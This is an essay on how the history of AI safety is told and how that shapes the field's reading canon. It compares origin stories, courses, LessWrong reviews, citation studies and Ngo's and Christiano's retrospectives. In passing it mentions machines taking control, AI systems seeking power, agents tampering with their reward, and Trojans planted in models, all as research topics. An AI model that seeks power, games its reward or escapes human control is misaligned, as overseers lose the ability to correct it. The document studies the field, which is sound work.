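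| Beginning | Who tells it | Definition it supports | Who gains standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, Wiener and Good, 1950–1965 | Burden and colleagues (Turing and Good); Shi and colleagues and Wang (Wiener) | Mostly the Catastrophic Conception | People whose worries about advanced AI sound like science fiction to others |
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom, 2000–2014 | Burden and colleagues; MIRI | Catastrophic Conception | MIRI, philosophers of existential risk and their early donors |
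| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | Harding and Kirk-Giannini, for the technical agenda | Safety Conception, but limited to accidents | Machine-learning researchers and the companies that employ them |
| Safety engineering and technology ethics | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh; *Studying People to Study AI* | Engineering or Safety Conception | Engineers, ethicists and social scientists |

The 2016 beginning is the most convenient for AI companies. *Concrete Problems* is about unintended harm from badly designed AI systems, from a clumsy cleaning robot to a superintelligence. It does not cover deliberate misuse of a well-designed system. If the field starts there, it starts as a branch of machine learning, with authors from Google and OpenAI among others. Two of the six, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. But the paper does not claim to start from nothing, and its section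 on related efforts covers both futurists worried about advanced AI and engineers who verify safety-critical systems.

Some accounts use several beginnings for different purposes. *Studying People to Study AI* traces AI safety and AI ethics to shared roots in technology ethics, the social study of technology and safety engineering, including Charles Perrow's 1984 work on accidents. But it names Bostrom and Yudkowsky as the intellectual roots of alignment, and dates the formation of both fields to the mid-2010s. Using several beginnings is much less useful for winning an argument than choosing a single date, but it is probably more accurate.

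Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the Safety Conception partly because they expect it to reduce harm the most. They support this by comparing imagined research communities, and in the one that adopts the Safety Conception, people choose projects purely by how much harm each would prevent. Such a community would do well, but a broad definition doesn't guarantee that anyone would choose projects that way. Their argument from existing research is better. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the contents of its training text, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to separate fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also have a stake in the definition, because the Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical estimates of catastrophic risk, and one of their examples of such work is a paper that Kirk-Giannini co-wrote.

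### From Turing to an academic discipline

Burden wrote the fullest practitioner history with Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone for *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), a volume from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where all three had worked. In the first paragraph, they define their subject, "AI existential safety", as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. This is a version of the Catastrophic Conception.

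They divide the history into three eras. Before 2000, a few thinkers speculated about intelligent machines. From 2000 to 2014, Yudkowsky and Bostrom brought more rigour by treating AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the breakthroughs in deep learning that began in 2012, the field grew, and its researchers ran experiments and questioned its early assumptions. The authors present each era as an improvement on the one before, and say at the outset that readers will see the field maturing "from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline".

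Alan Turing is named in the chapter's title but has only a small part in it, mainly as a distinguished precedent for speculating. Burden and colleagues quote his 1950 paper, where he admits to having no very convincing arguments for his views on whether machines could think and defends conjecture as a guide to useful research. The quotation contains no warning, and the chapter does not mention the one Turing gave in a 1951 talk, when he told his audience to expect machines to take control at some stage.

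I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, has a better claim to be there. In 1965 he argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, drew heavily on Good for his 1993 essay on the "singularity", the point at which such progress would leave people behind. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute took its name from this idea.

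The chapter simplifies the next stage by crediting Yudkowsky with founding the institute and omitting his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its claims about the importance of Bostrom's book also become stronger. Burden and colleagues first write that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the later growth in research and funding. They conclude that recent progress is "due in no small part to" the book and deep learning, but they don't measure the book's effect anywhere in between.

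The chapter does not mention *Concrete Problems*, although it discusses later tests for side effects, reward gaming and safe exploration, three of that paper's five problems. The chapter's focus on existential risk may explain the omission, but a reader could conclude that the field's experimental work grew out of *Superintelligence*.

Burden and colleagues nevertheless include much that a pure advocate would have cut. They report that the Singularity Institute originally meant to build advanced AI, and that nobody knows exactly when it changed course. They call the astronomer Martin Rees's doubts about the singularity "perfectly reasonable", though Rees, who co-founded the Cambridge centre and co-edited the volume, had compared belief in it to belief in the Rapture. They then review objections to the early arguments. Ben Garfinkel, for example, pointed out that most possible aeroplane designs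 have at least one window open, yet engineers build planes with the windows shut. Likewise, most possible AI designs might seek power, but that would not tell us much about the designs people will choose.

After each objection, Burden and colleagues conclude that the case for existential risk still holds or is at least plausible. Most of the objectors they discuss, such as Garfinkel, Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo, worked on AI risk themselves. The chapter barely mentions critics of the field as a whole. It cites a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others for its description of language models as "stochastic parrots", but not for its warnings about their social and environmental harms.

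The chapter ends by warning that only hundreds of people work on existential safety, which it calls an extreme shortfall, and urging readers to "redouble our efforts". The history clearly helps this appeal, because students are more likely to join an academic discipline with "shovel-ready questions" than a circle of futurists. The authors also cite their own research as part of the story, including a survey by Clarke and a paper by Whittlestone on the idea of transformative AI, as is normal in a survey chapter. The details about the Singularity Institute's original aims suggest that the authors were not just collecting flattering material. I trust their summaries of arguments more than their claims about what made the field grow.

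### Wiener's 1960 essay

Wiener does not appear in the chapter by Burden and colleagues, though other writers often name him as the first to state the alignment problem. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In May 1960 he published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in Science.

He first argued that machines that learn can develop strategies their programmers did not foresee, rejecting the view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Such machines also work much faster than people, so by the time anyone understands what a machine is doing, it may be too late to intervene. A machine pursues its goal literally, like the enchanted broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which fetches water until the house floods. A machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games might win by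 the rules of the game even if the country it was defending did not survive. People who cannot interrupt a machine therefore need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned to play better than he did, published a refutation in Science that September. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. He agreed that machines can exceed their designers' limits and be dangerous, but pointed out that the same is true of cars.

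Samuel had a good answer to the idea of machines that rebel, but a much weaker one to Wiener's point about purposes, since Wiener feared a machine that faithfully carries out a badly chosen instruction. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions resemble what Bostrom later called instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which are useful for almost any final goal. Present-day neural networks also learn behaviour that no programmer specified, which counts against Samuel's general claim.

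Wiener was right early, but alignment researchers seem mostly to have found him after developing their own ideas. Stuart Russell quotes Wiener's sentence about purposes in *Human Compatible*, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues quoted it in a 2016 paper on machines that learn what people want by observing them. But that paper built on inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that Andrew Ng and Russell had published in 2000 with other uses in mind, such as modelling how animals learn. Yudkowsky and Bostrom's ideas about runaway intelligence have a clearer source in Good and Vinge. An indirect influence from Wiener is still quite possible, because Good and Turing both belonged to the Ratio Club, a small British dining club for people interested in cybernetics.

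Wiener is a useful forerunner for Russell, who wants mainstream computer scientists to take the problem seriously. For that purpose, a famous mathematician writing in Science is a better choice than Yudkowsky, who began, roughly speaking, as a teenager on a futurist mailing list. Wang uses Wiener's Science essay for the opposite purpose, to argue that the existential-risk idea of safety is only one tradition, with its own peculiar history. Wang reads Wiener as warning that machines might question human control and then dominate us, and quotes a line about the approaching "dominance of the machine". In the full sentence, Wiener names a forerunner of his own, crediting the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler with foreseeing that catastrophe.

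### Eugenics and the TESCREAL account

Critics of AI safety have also traced its origins. The best-known account is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism (which seeks to overcome human limits through technology), extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), including much of the work called AI safety, and that they descend from the twentieth-century eugenics movement.

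Several links in this chain are sound. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Yudkowsky took part in extropian discussions before he wrote about AI risk. Burden and colleagues, who wrote the fullest practitioner history, say very little about this background, so the critics add something useful. Both accounts treat Bostrom and Yudkowsky as central, which is more credible because the writers otherwise disagree so strongly. Ngo, writing from inside the field, also gives the early rationalists an important part.

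A link from Huxley to Bostrom does not show that a researcher who joined Google in 2015 to work on robust image classifiers inherited anything from eugenics. An idea's origin also does not settle whether it is true. Good's argument about self-improving machines would be just as strong or weak if an opponent of eugenics had thought of it.

Replies came mostly from people with ties to the movements. In 2023, when the acronym was already circulating, the transhumanist sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared the idea to a conspiracy theory and complained that it lumped together philosophies with incompatible beliefs. Ozy Brennan, a writer close to effective altruism, made a similar objection in Asterisk magazine in 2024 and added that Torres had taken philosophical thought experiments out of context. These critics' loyalties do not make them wrong, and the movements do disagree, sometimes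 fiercely, about whether anyone should build AGI at all. But Gebru and Torres can reasonably answer that groups that disagree may still share members, donors and assumptions.

The genealogy also supports Gebru and Torres's recommendation that developers give up on AGI and build systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose that engineers can test properly. If AI safety descends from eugenics, its practitioners look like poor guides to policy, and researchers who study present harms look like better ones. But the recommendation can be defended without the genealogy, because a system that is supposed to do everything is hard to test.

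### A systematic review as a genealogy

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted papers instead. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They narrowed the search to the stages of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. This gave them 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems*. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

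Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning unreliable results from messy or unusual data. The second most common was lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. The rarest was "undesirable behaviour", such as agents that tamper with their own reward signal. This category also contained the few papers directly about existential risk. They concluded that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and is a natural extension of older work on technological safety.

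The search terms probably contributed to this result, since a search for "robust" returns many papers on robustness to noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh required papers to have a safety motivation, which should have removed some of these, but they had to judge each case. The review also left out most preprints and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers worried about existential risk have published much of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions and ask readers to interpret the findings with caution. The review is good evidence that a large peer-reviewed literature on AI safety has little to do with extinction, but it is a poor guide to that literature's share of the whole field.

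Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh state their present purpose explicitly. They worry that a focus on existential risk excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and they hope a broader picture will bring in more people and funding. Engineers, ethicists and anyone who works on the faults of current systems would gain standing. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that existential risk remains an important subject for research and policy.

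As history, their argument has the same weakness as the case for Wiener. They point out that research on robust classifiers resembles reliability engineering, and that training an agent in simulation resembles putting a pilot in a flight simulator. But two groups can develop similar methods because they face similar problems. To show that AI safety grew out of aviation safety, a historian would need evidence that AI researchers had learned from aviation engineers, such as citations, collaborations or shared training.

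## How histories settle what newcomers should read

Where a history of AI safety begins helps determine the field's canon, the works that newcomers are expected to know and authors to cite. A teacher who traces the field to aircraft and nuclear engineering will probably start students on Charles Perrow's work on accidents, while one who traces it to fears of superintelligence is more likely to start them on Nick Bostrom.

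AI safety has many newcomers. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. Much of that growth came from deliberate recruitment and training. Most of these people missed the events that the field's histories describe, so they depend on what more experienced colleagues tell them and give them to read.

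### From a history to a reading list

An author who divides the past into steps needs a work to represent each step and a phrase to sum up what it contributed. Collini likens this to handing out medals at the end of a campaign. Naming forerunners implies that the discipline exists, just as awarding medals implies that the campaign succeeded. Work that led nowhere, or to some other field, is left out. Collini's example is astrology, which occupied some of the most sophisticated minds of the Renaissance but has no modern university department to write its history.

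In his 1962 book on scientific revolutions, Thomas Kuhn explains why textbooks exaggerate continuity. Textbooks teach the current theory, so someone has to rewrite them after a revolution. The new version usually includes a little history, in an introductory chapter or in scattered references to great scientists, and its author picks out the parts of their work that look like contributions to today's problems. For example, Newton credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity makes a falling body cover a distance proportional to the square of the time. Galileo had found the mathematical relation but rarely mentioned forces when discussing it, so Newton was crediting him with answering a question that could be asked only within Newton's physics.

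Something similar happens even in careful accounts of AI safety. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum post from July 2026, opens by rejecting the usual story, in which philosophers raised the alarm and engineers took up the problem when large language models arrived. Its author instead built a table of 323 sourced events between 2005 and June 2026. But the post dates MIRI's founding to 2005, five years late, and files it under agent foundations, which by the post's own account began only in 2013.

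A smaller example is the sketch of the field's origins in *Mind the Gap!*, which says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky raised the concerns that *Concrete Problems* (2016) then made technical. For Yudkowsky's concerns, the sketch cites a book he published with Nate Soares in 2025. A reader who followed the reference would find his views on present-day AI methods, published nine years after *Concrete Problems*.

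Such potted histories are short enough to compare exactly. The table shows the early figures in three of them: the sketch in *Mind the Gap!*, a sentence in the introduction to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, and the origin story in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

| Early figure or work | *Mind the Gap!* | *Epistemic Norms* | Transformer |
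|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | *Superintelligence* (2014) and a talk | Works from 2011 and 2014 | A 2003 paper with the paperclip thought experiment |
| Yudkowsky | The 2025 book with Soares | Absent | His writings on existential risk, and his Harry Potter fan fiction |
| Stuart Russell | Absent | A 2015 article with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark | His research centre at Berkeley, founded in 2016 |
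| *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Present | Present | Absent |

Only Bostrom appears in all three histories. Both research papers also present *Concrete Problems* as a later development of his ideas. His ideas are one of its sources, but a student who first reads the paper as a sequel to *Superintelligence* has little reason to follow its references to safety engineering.

### Merton's history and systematics

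The American sociologist Robert Merton thought his colleagues were confusing the history of sociological theory with what he called its systematics, and he distinguished the two in a 1967 essay. The history includes everything, even false starts, outdated doctrines and mistakes. The systematics is the much smaller body of theory that has survived empirical testing, and it is what a working sociologist needs. Merton complained that most books were neither, and instead offered critical summaries of past theories, enlivened by details of the theorists' lives.

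Graham and colleagues included a chapter on Merton's distinction in their 1983 volume. By then some historians of sociology had begun to write the fuller kind of history Merton wanted, and they openly acknowledged that its value to sociologists differed from that of systematic theory. Choosing what to include was still a problem. Hinkle (1982) examined the prefaces and introductions of histories of sociological theory from 1915 to 1981 and found hardly any discussion of how to make that choice. Hinkle thought even Merton had not addressed the question directly.

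Reading lists in AI safety often leave unclear why a work is included. A course might assign *Superintelligence* because its arguments still hold, or because it persuaded many people to join the field. The first reason concerns the field's current theory and the second its history. A student who can't tell which applies may assume that an influential argument has been tested.

*Epistemic Norms* provides a little evidence on how much testing goes on. Keivan Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers for it and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt to break the system) of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person can't show much about a whole field, and Navaie was arguing for a code of practice that would require independent verification. Still, the statistical upper limit on the share of papers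 citing such a check was only about 28%. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations or remaining risks. If the pilot is at all representative, little of the canon has passed Merton's test yet.

### Introductory courses

Richard Ngo, who published his history of the field in 2026, had earlier written the curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, which was the best-known introductory course for several years. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, created an alternative course on machine learning safety, called Intro to ML Safety. Both men therefore had unusual influence over what newcomers read.

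The 2022 versions of the two courses introduced the field quite differently. Ngo began with reasons to expect very capable AI and ways it could acquire the wrong goals. He then covered possible remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and offered agent foundations as an option near the end. Burden and colleagues tell the field's history in roughly this order, with the philosophical worry first and the experiments later. Hendrycks began with hazard analysis and models of accidents, both from safety engineering, and then covered the reliability and monitoring of neural networks. He left most discussion of extinction until the end.

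The two courses overlapped more in topics than in readings. Both covered interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, and the worry that AI systems might seek power. But Ngo assigned many forum posts, including Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", while Hendrycks relied mainly on machine-learning papers. Hendrycks also devoted much more of his course to anomaly detection and to Trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and can later trigger. His 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, kept the engineering approach and includes a chapter on safety engineering.

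The choice of course can affect what people cite. In *Academic AI safety alignment reading list*, Zak asked an effective altruism forum for mostly peer-reviewed articles and preprints, hoping to read and cite more of this literature. One reply recommended the readings from Hendrycks's course, especially those on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) and Trojans. A reply recommending Ngo's course would have led Zak to different authors. This is only one exchange, but it shows a course list becoming a source of citations for someone outside the field.

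Donors also have some say in what newcomers read. According to Transformer, a small circle of funders with ties to effective altruism pays for many of the programmes that train alignment researchers, including MATS, where applications grew about twentyfold in three years. Transformer gets most of its own money from the largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Donors choose which programmes can afford to teach the readings, though the article doesn't show that they choose the readings themselves.

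### Votes, yearly reviews and rival lists

LessWrong holds a formal annual review to decide which of its posts deserve to last. The first review, in 2019, covered posts from 2018. Posts must be at least a year old. Members nominate them with a preliminary vote, write reviews of the nominees, and then hold a final vote.

In the final vote, each member has a limited budget of points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. Under the scale that LessWrong adopted after the first rounds, a vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so a vote of strength one uses 1 point, a four uses 10 and a nine uses 45. A member could give nine posts a vote of strength one each with a fifth of the points needed to give one post a nine. The rule favours posts that many people rate fairly highly over posts that a few people love. LessWrong printed the winners from the early rounds as books.

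The delay is a good idea because it keeps a week's excitement from determining what people read years later. The written reviews are also small histories, since reviewers usually ask whether a post has held up and what came of it. But the voters are established members. In the first round, only those with at least 1,000 karma, the site's points for well-received contributions, could vote. People who left because they disliked LessWrong's approach have no say in which posts are chosen.

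Transformer reports that a researcher who wants to join the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's more selective offshoot, must first gain "significant trust" from existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. One way to earn that trust is to post a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong.

Yearly literature reviews cover more ground. From 2016 to 2021 a contributor writing as Larks published an annual survey of alignment research, organised by institution, to help donors decide where to give. This suits donors, but readers could easily miss a researcher without an institution. The Alignment Forum's *Academic Papers* page lists a more recent example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. The series it belongs to sorts work by research agenda and includes criticisms of the agendas alongside their main papers, which very few reading lists do.

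Some people want a different canon altogether. *If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training* (2026) complains that too many researchers are naive about power and about how technology and society develop together, and prescribes books to fill the gap. It concedes that many writers of such texts examine a terrible problem at length and then apologise for having no answer, which it attributes to their ignorance of history. A newcomer who accepted this argument would spend less time on Bostrom and more on political history.

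### Evidence on who works with whom and who cites whom

Several studies of the community or its literature give some idea of how the canon spreads and how far it reaches, but none directly measured the effect of a history.

Ahmed and colleagues' 2024 study comes closest to describing how a newcomer encounters the canon. They examined how forums, forecasting, prize competitions, career advice and research papers sustain the community. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums. They say this story approximates a real path into the field. Because the study is qualitative, it can explain how such a path works, but it can't show how many people take it or whether reading the book is what leads them into the field.

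In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed also described the research as "almost like writing a contemporary history of this moment". She wanted to record how some ideas became mainstream before people forgot the alternatives, and mentioned the expert systems of the 1980s, which reasoned from hand-written rules. The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power, whose editors had invited papers that were struggling to get published elsewhere. Contributors helped review one another's work, which may have protected unpopular arguments from unfair rejection but also meant that sympathetic readers did much of the checking.

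*Mind the Gap!*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. After a language model discarded irrelevant matches, 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors remained. Roytburg and Miller then studied collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and conclude that the two fields are largely separate.

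The division is probably real but less sharp than this figure suggests. By the paper's keyword scores, 51% of authors in the network had worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller report that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and take this as a sign that the links are fragile. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. Better evidence of a division is that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

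Co-authorship is also a poor measure of a canon, because people often read and cite work by researchers they have never met. Roytburg and Miller chose it because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence, and they acknowledge that their results concern social separation more than intellectual separation. They selected papers using safety keywords from surveys that deal with the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, and Hendrycks's textbook was one of their sources. Researchers whose work doesn't fit that agenda are less likely to be in the data, so the study partly assumes the canon it might be used to identify.

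*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a map of the literature, has a similar problem. It compares 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to group the papers by the terms and topics in their titles and abstracts, then coded the risks and remedies by hand. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that people already suffer, while safety papers focused on anticipating risks from capabilities that AI systems might develop. Transparency, reproducibility and weak governance were concerns in both literatures.

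For the ethics half of the map, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, from 2018 onwards. AI safety had no equivalent, so they started with the papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, and added 1,397 from 35 organisations and various individuals, which they found through references in previous surveys. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI and MIRI, but a researcher whom the earlier surveys had overlooked would have had trouble getting onto it. They excluded blog posts because these usually lack useful metadata, although they note that researchers often discuss new safety work on blogs first. Christiano's forum posts, which Ngo assigned to beginners, would therefore be missing from the map, however many people had read them.

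Citation counts show more directly who is read. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project, found American authors on 30% of AI safety articles but on 44% of the most-cited tenth. Chinese-affiliated authors were on 12% of all articles and 18% of the most-cited tenth, and European authors were on 18% and 17%. The data exclude articles published only in Chinese. ETO also defines AI safety much more broadly than the literature map does, counting 11,829 American articles between 2019 and 2024, more than six times the number in the map's entire safety half.

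American work is more prominent among the most cited papers than in the field as a whole. This could be because it is better, because it came earlier, or because Americans wrote many of the syllabuses. We can't tell from citation counts which of these explanations hold, or whether an author cites *Concrete Problems* after learning from it or only because papers on the subject usually do.

To find out whether histories influence reading, a researcher would need to know what people read before and after reading one. Courses revise their syllabuses fairly often, and these changes could provide some evidence. If a course dropped a paper, its later graduates might cite that paper less than earlier graduates did, while citing the remaining readings about as often. This difference would show only the effect of the reading list. To isolate the effect of the history, a researcher could give two groups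 of students the same list with different introductions, one starting from Bostrom and the other from safety engineering, and compare what they choose to read next.

### The case for a shared canon

Every field has to select what newcomers should read, and nobody entering AI safety could read even the 1,780 papers in the literature map. Collini criticizes discipline history, but he accepts that all historical writing involves selection and some translation into present-day language. A shared canon also lets people skip the preliminaries, so two researchers who both know what reward hacking is can start by discussing where they disagree.

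Researchers who expect very powerful AI to arrive soon have another reason to want a short reading list. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. For someone who believes that, six months is a long time to spend on the history of technology before starting research.

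These are good reasons for having a list, but they don't favour any particular one, and a list with the wrong omissions can waste more time than it saves. Transformer reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network.) These researchers have an interest in defending their own field, and Transformer gives no count of the reinvented methods. Still, a student trained only on the safety literature could easily make this mistake, because the earlier work appeared in journals and conferences that the usual histories of AI safety leave out.

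Kuhn also saw advantages in a narrow scientific education. He thought it prepared students almost perfectly for solving puzzles within an established tradition, but much less well for a crisis, when scientists need a new approach. AI safety has few settled puzzles of that kind. Hendrycks has called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided, Ngo wants to revive agent foundations, and plenty of researchers disagree with both. Students who will have to choose between such programmes need to know what the losing side argued in earlier disputes.

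A course could keep its list short and still help with this by using Merton's distinction to mark which readings it assigns because their arguments still stand and which it assigns to explain how the field developed. Its designers would probably disagree about which group *Superintelligence* belongs in.

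## Retrospectives that argue for a research agenda

AI safety researchers often use accounts of the field's past to argue for what to work on next. Richard Ngo does this at length in *What just happened?*, which leads up to a recommendation to work on agent foundations. He has published two instalments, both in 2026, and promises more. Paul Christiano, the researcher Ngo criticizes most, covered part of the same period in a 2023 retrospective and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

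### Ngo's account of the past decade

Ngo's story begins with the early rationalists around LessWrong, whom he credits with great intellectual clarity. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a LessWrong reply to the first instalment, summarises the theory of science behind this praise, which is that science progresses when people develop insightful new concepts that link up into a new ontology, or way of dividing up a subject. In the rationalists' ontology, future AI systems were agents whose goals would be hard to predict and could be disastrous for people. Wei Dai, who took part in the early debates, doubts that the rationalists had such clarity, because MIRI planned for years to build a self-improving AI itself, using a small team.

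The community then sought mainstream approval. Ngo admits that the rationalists had given machine-learning researchers some reason for hostility by treating informal arguments about AI risk as far more decisive than they were. But he thinks the rationalists spent too much effort winning over sceptics and too little developing their own ideas. He pushed for this engagement himself and now considers that a significant mistake. Ngo also blames the growing influence of effective altruism, whose followers justified research by its expected consequences, even though someone who wants to work on a project can nearly always imagine a future in which it helps.

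Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. Its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was eight times what MIRI got that year. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, has said the grant was partly meant to secure a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years. Ngo thinks Karnofsky had been wrong about AGI for eight years and then immediately made a very similar mistake.

*Stephen Fowler's Shortform* estimates that the $30 million Open Philanthropy granted to OpenAI could have funded an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade at MIRI's 2017 budget, or about four years at its 2020 budget. It also cites OpenAI's 2017 cloud computing bill of $7.9 million, a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of about $32 million. Open Philanthropy spread the grant over three years, so it covered roughly a third of OpenAI's costs at that rate. OpenAI had other rich backers and would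 probably have survived without the grant. The contrast with MIRI also became less stark in 2020, when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $7.7 million.

Christiano's 2016 post on prosaic alignment is the turning point of the story. Morgan S quotes its central reasoning, which is that researchers might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, wouldn't know how to align it, and might not learn how by building it. Christiano concluded that researchers should study this case right away. He was arguing against people who thought it was too early to do useful work, and against people, especially at MIRI, who thought aligning such an AGI was probably infeasible.

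Ngo thinks Christiano spoiled a reasonable idea by joining OpenAI, where he worked on projects that colleagues justified on quite different grounds. As Christiano's forecasts came true, people took them as evidence for OpenAI's strategy too. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there. He says prosaic alignment turned into "pragmatic alignment", his term for the people who accepted arguments about consequences as reasons to build AI systems or ally with AI companies, and who almost never objected when others misused those arguments.

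The best evidence for the story is the order of the projects. Around 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for scalable oversight, meaning supervision that still works when an AI's output is too complicated for a person to check unaided. Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, would combine many models that imitate people into a more capable whole. But their engineering work was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. They started with simple behaviours in toy environments, and at OpenAI the work led to InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. Some alignment researchers also joined WebGPT, a project to let a model browse the internet, because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. Ngo reports that a researcher on the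 team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Senior researchers at DeepMind had expected AGI to come from agents that learned in virtual worlds. Irving arrived from OpenAI and, with Jack Rae, started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, in 2020. He then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot that used RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said that he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but that a real chatbot needed it. Ngo finds the same pattern in Anthropic's early papers.

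This sequence is fairly well documented, but Ngo's explanation of it is more speculative. He suspects that many people were rationalising what they already wanted to do, and he includes himself, since prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Nobody can check this from the papers. One commenter offered a more mundane explanation, that making AI systems more capable was much easier than aligning them. If so, a more honest community might have ended up in much the same place. Ngo says he isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people can't be trusted with great power if they tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals, a tendency he calls pessimization.

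Ngo's best argument concerns overhangs, which are stocks of unused resources, such as spare computing power, that could make AI improve suddenly once somebody exploited them. Some researchers defended faster progress now, arguing that it would use up the overhang and make later progress slower. Ngo points out that people had said this about investment, algorithms and public understanding, each time assuming that some other bottleneck would hold AI back later. Any one of these claims could still be right, but they can't all be, because if safety researchers find reasons to relieve every bottleneck, none will be left to slow AI down.

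Sam Altman made the argument too. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that better algorithms would help reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo then heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power. He writes that he didn't really believe Altman had been lying about his motives until then.

### Why a correct forecast might not support a strategy

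Ngo concedes to Christiano that AI has come much closer to AGI without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that progress has been more gradual than Yudkowsky originally predicted. But he denies that being right about either vindicates Christiano's research strategy.

Ngo argues that developers could build an AI with ordinary deep learning and then use a deeper theory of intelligence to align it. Christiano left out this possibility when he contrasted prosaic alignment with trying to understand intelligence, as if such understanding could only be used to build a different kind of AI from scratch. The term "prosaic AI alignment" made the omission harder to notice, because it can mean either aligning prosaic AI or aligning AI by prosaic methods. Ngo wants to align prosaic AI by methods that aren't prosaic, and he thinks agent foundations could supply them.

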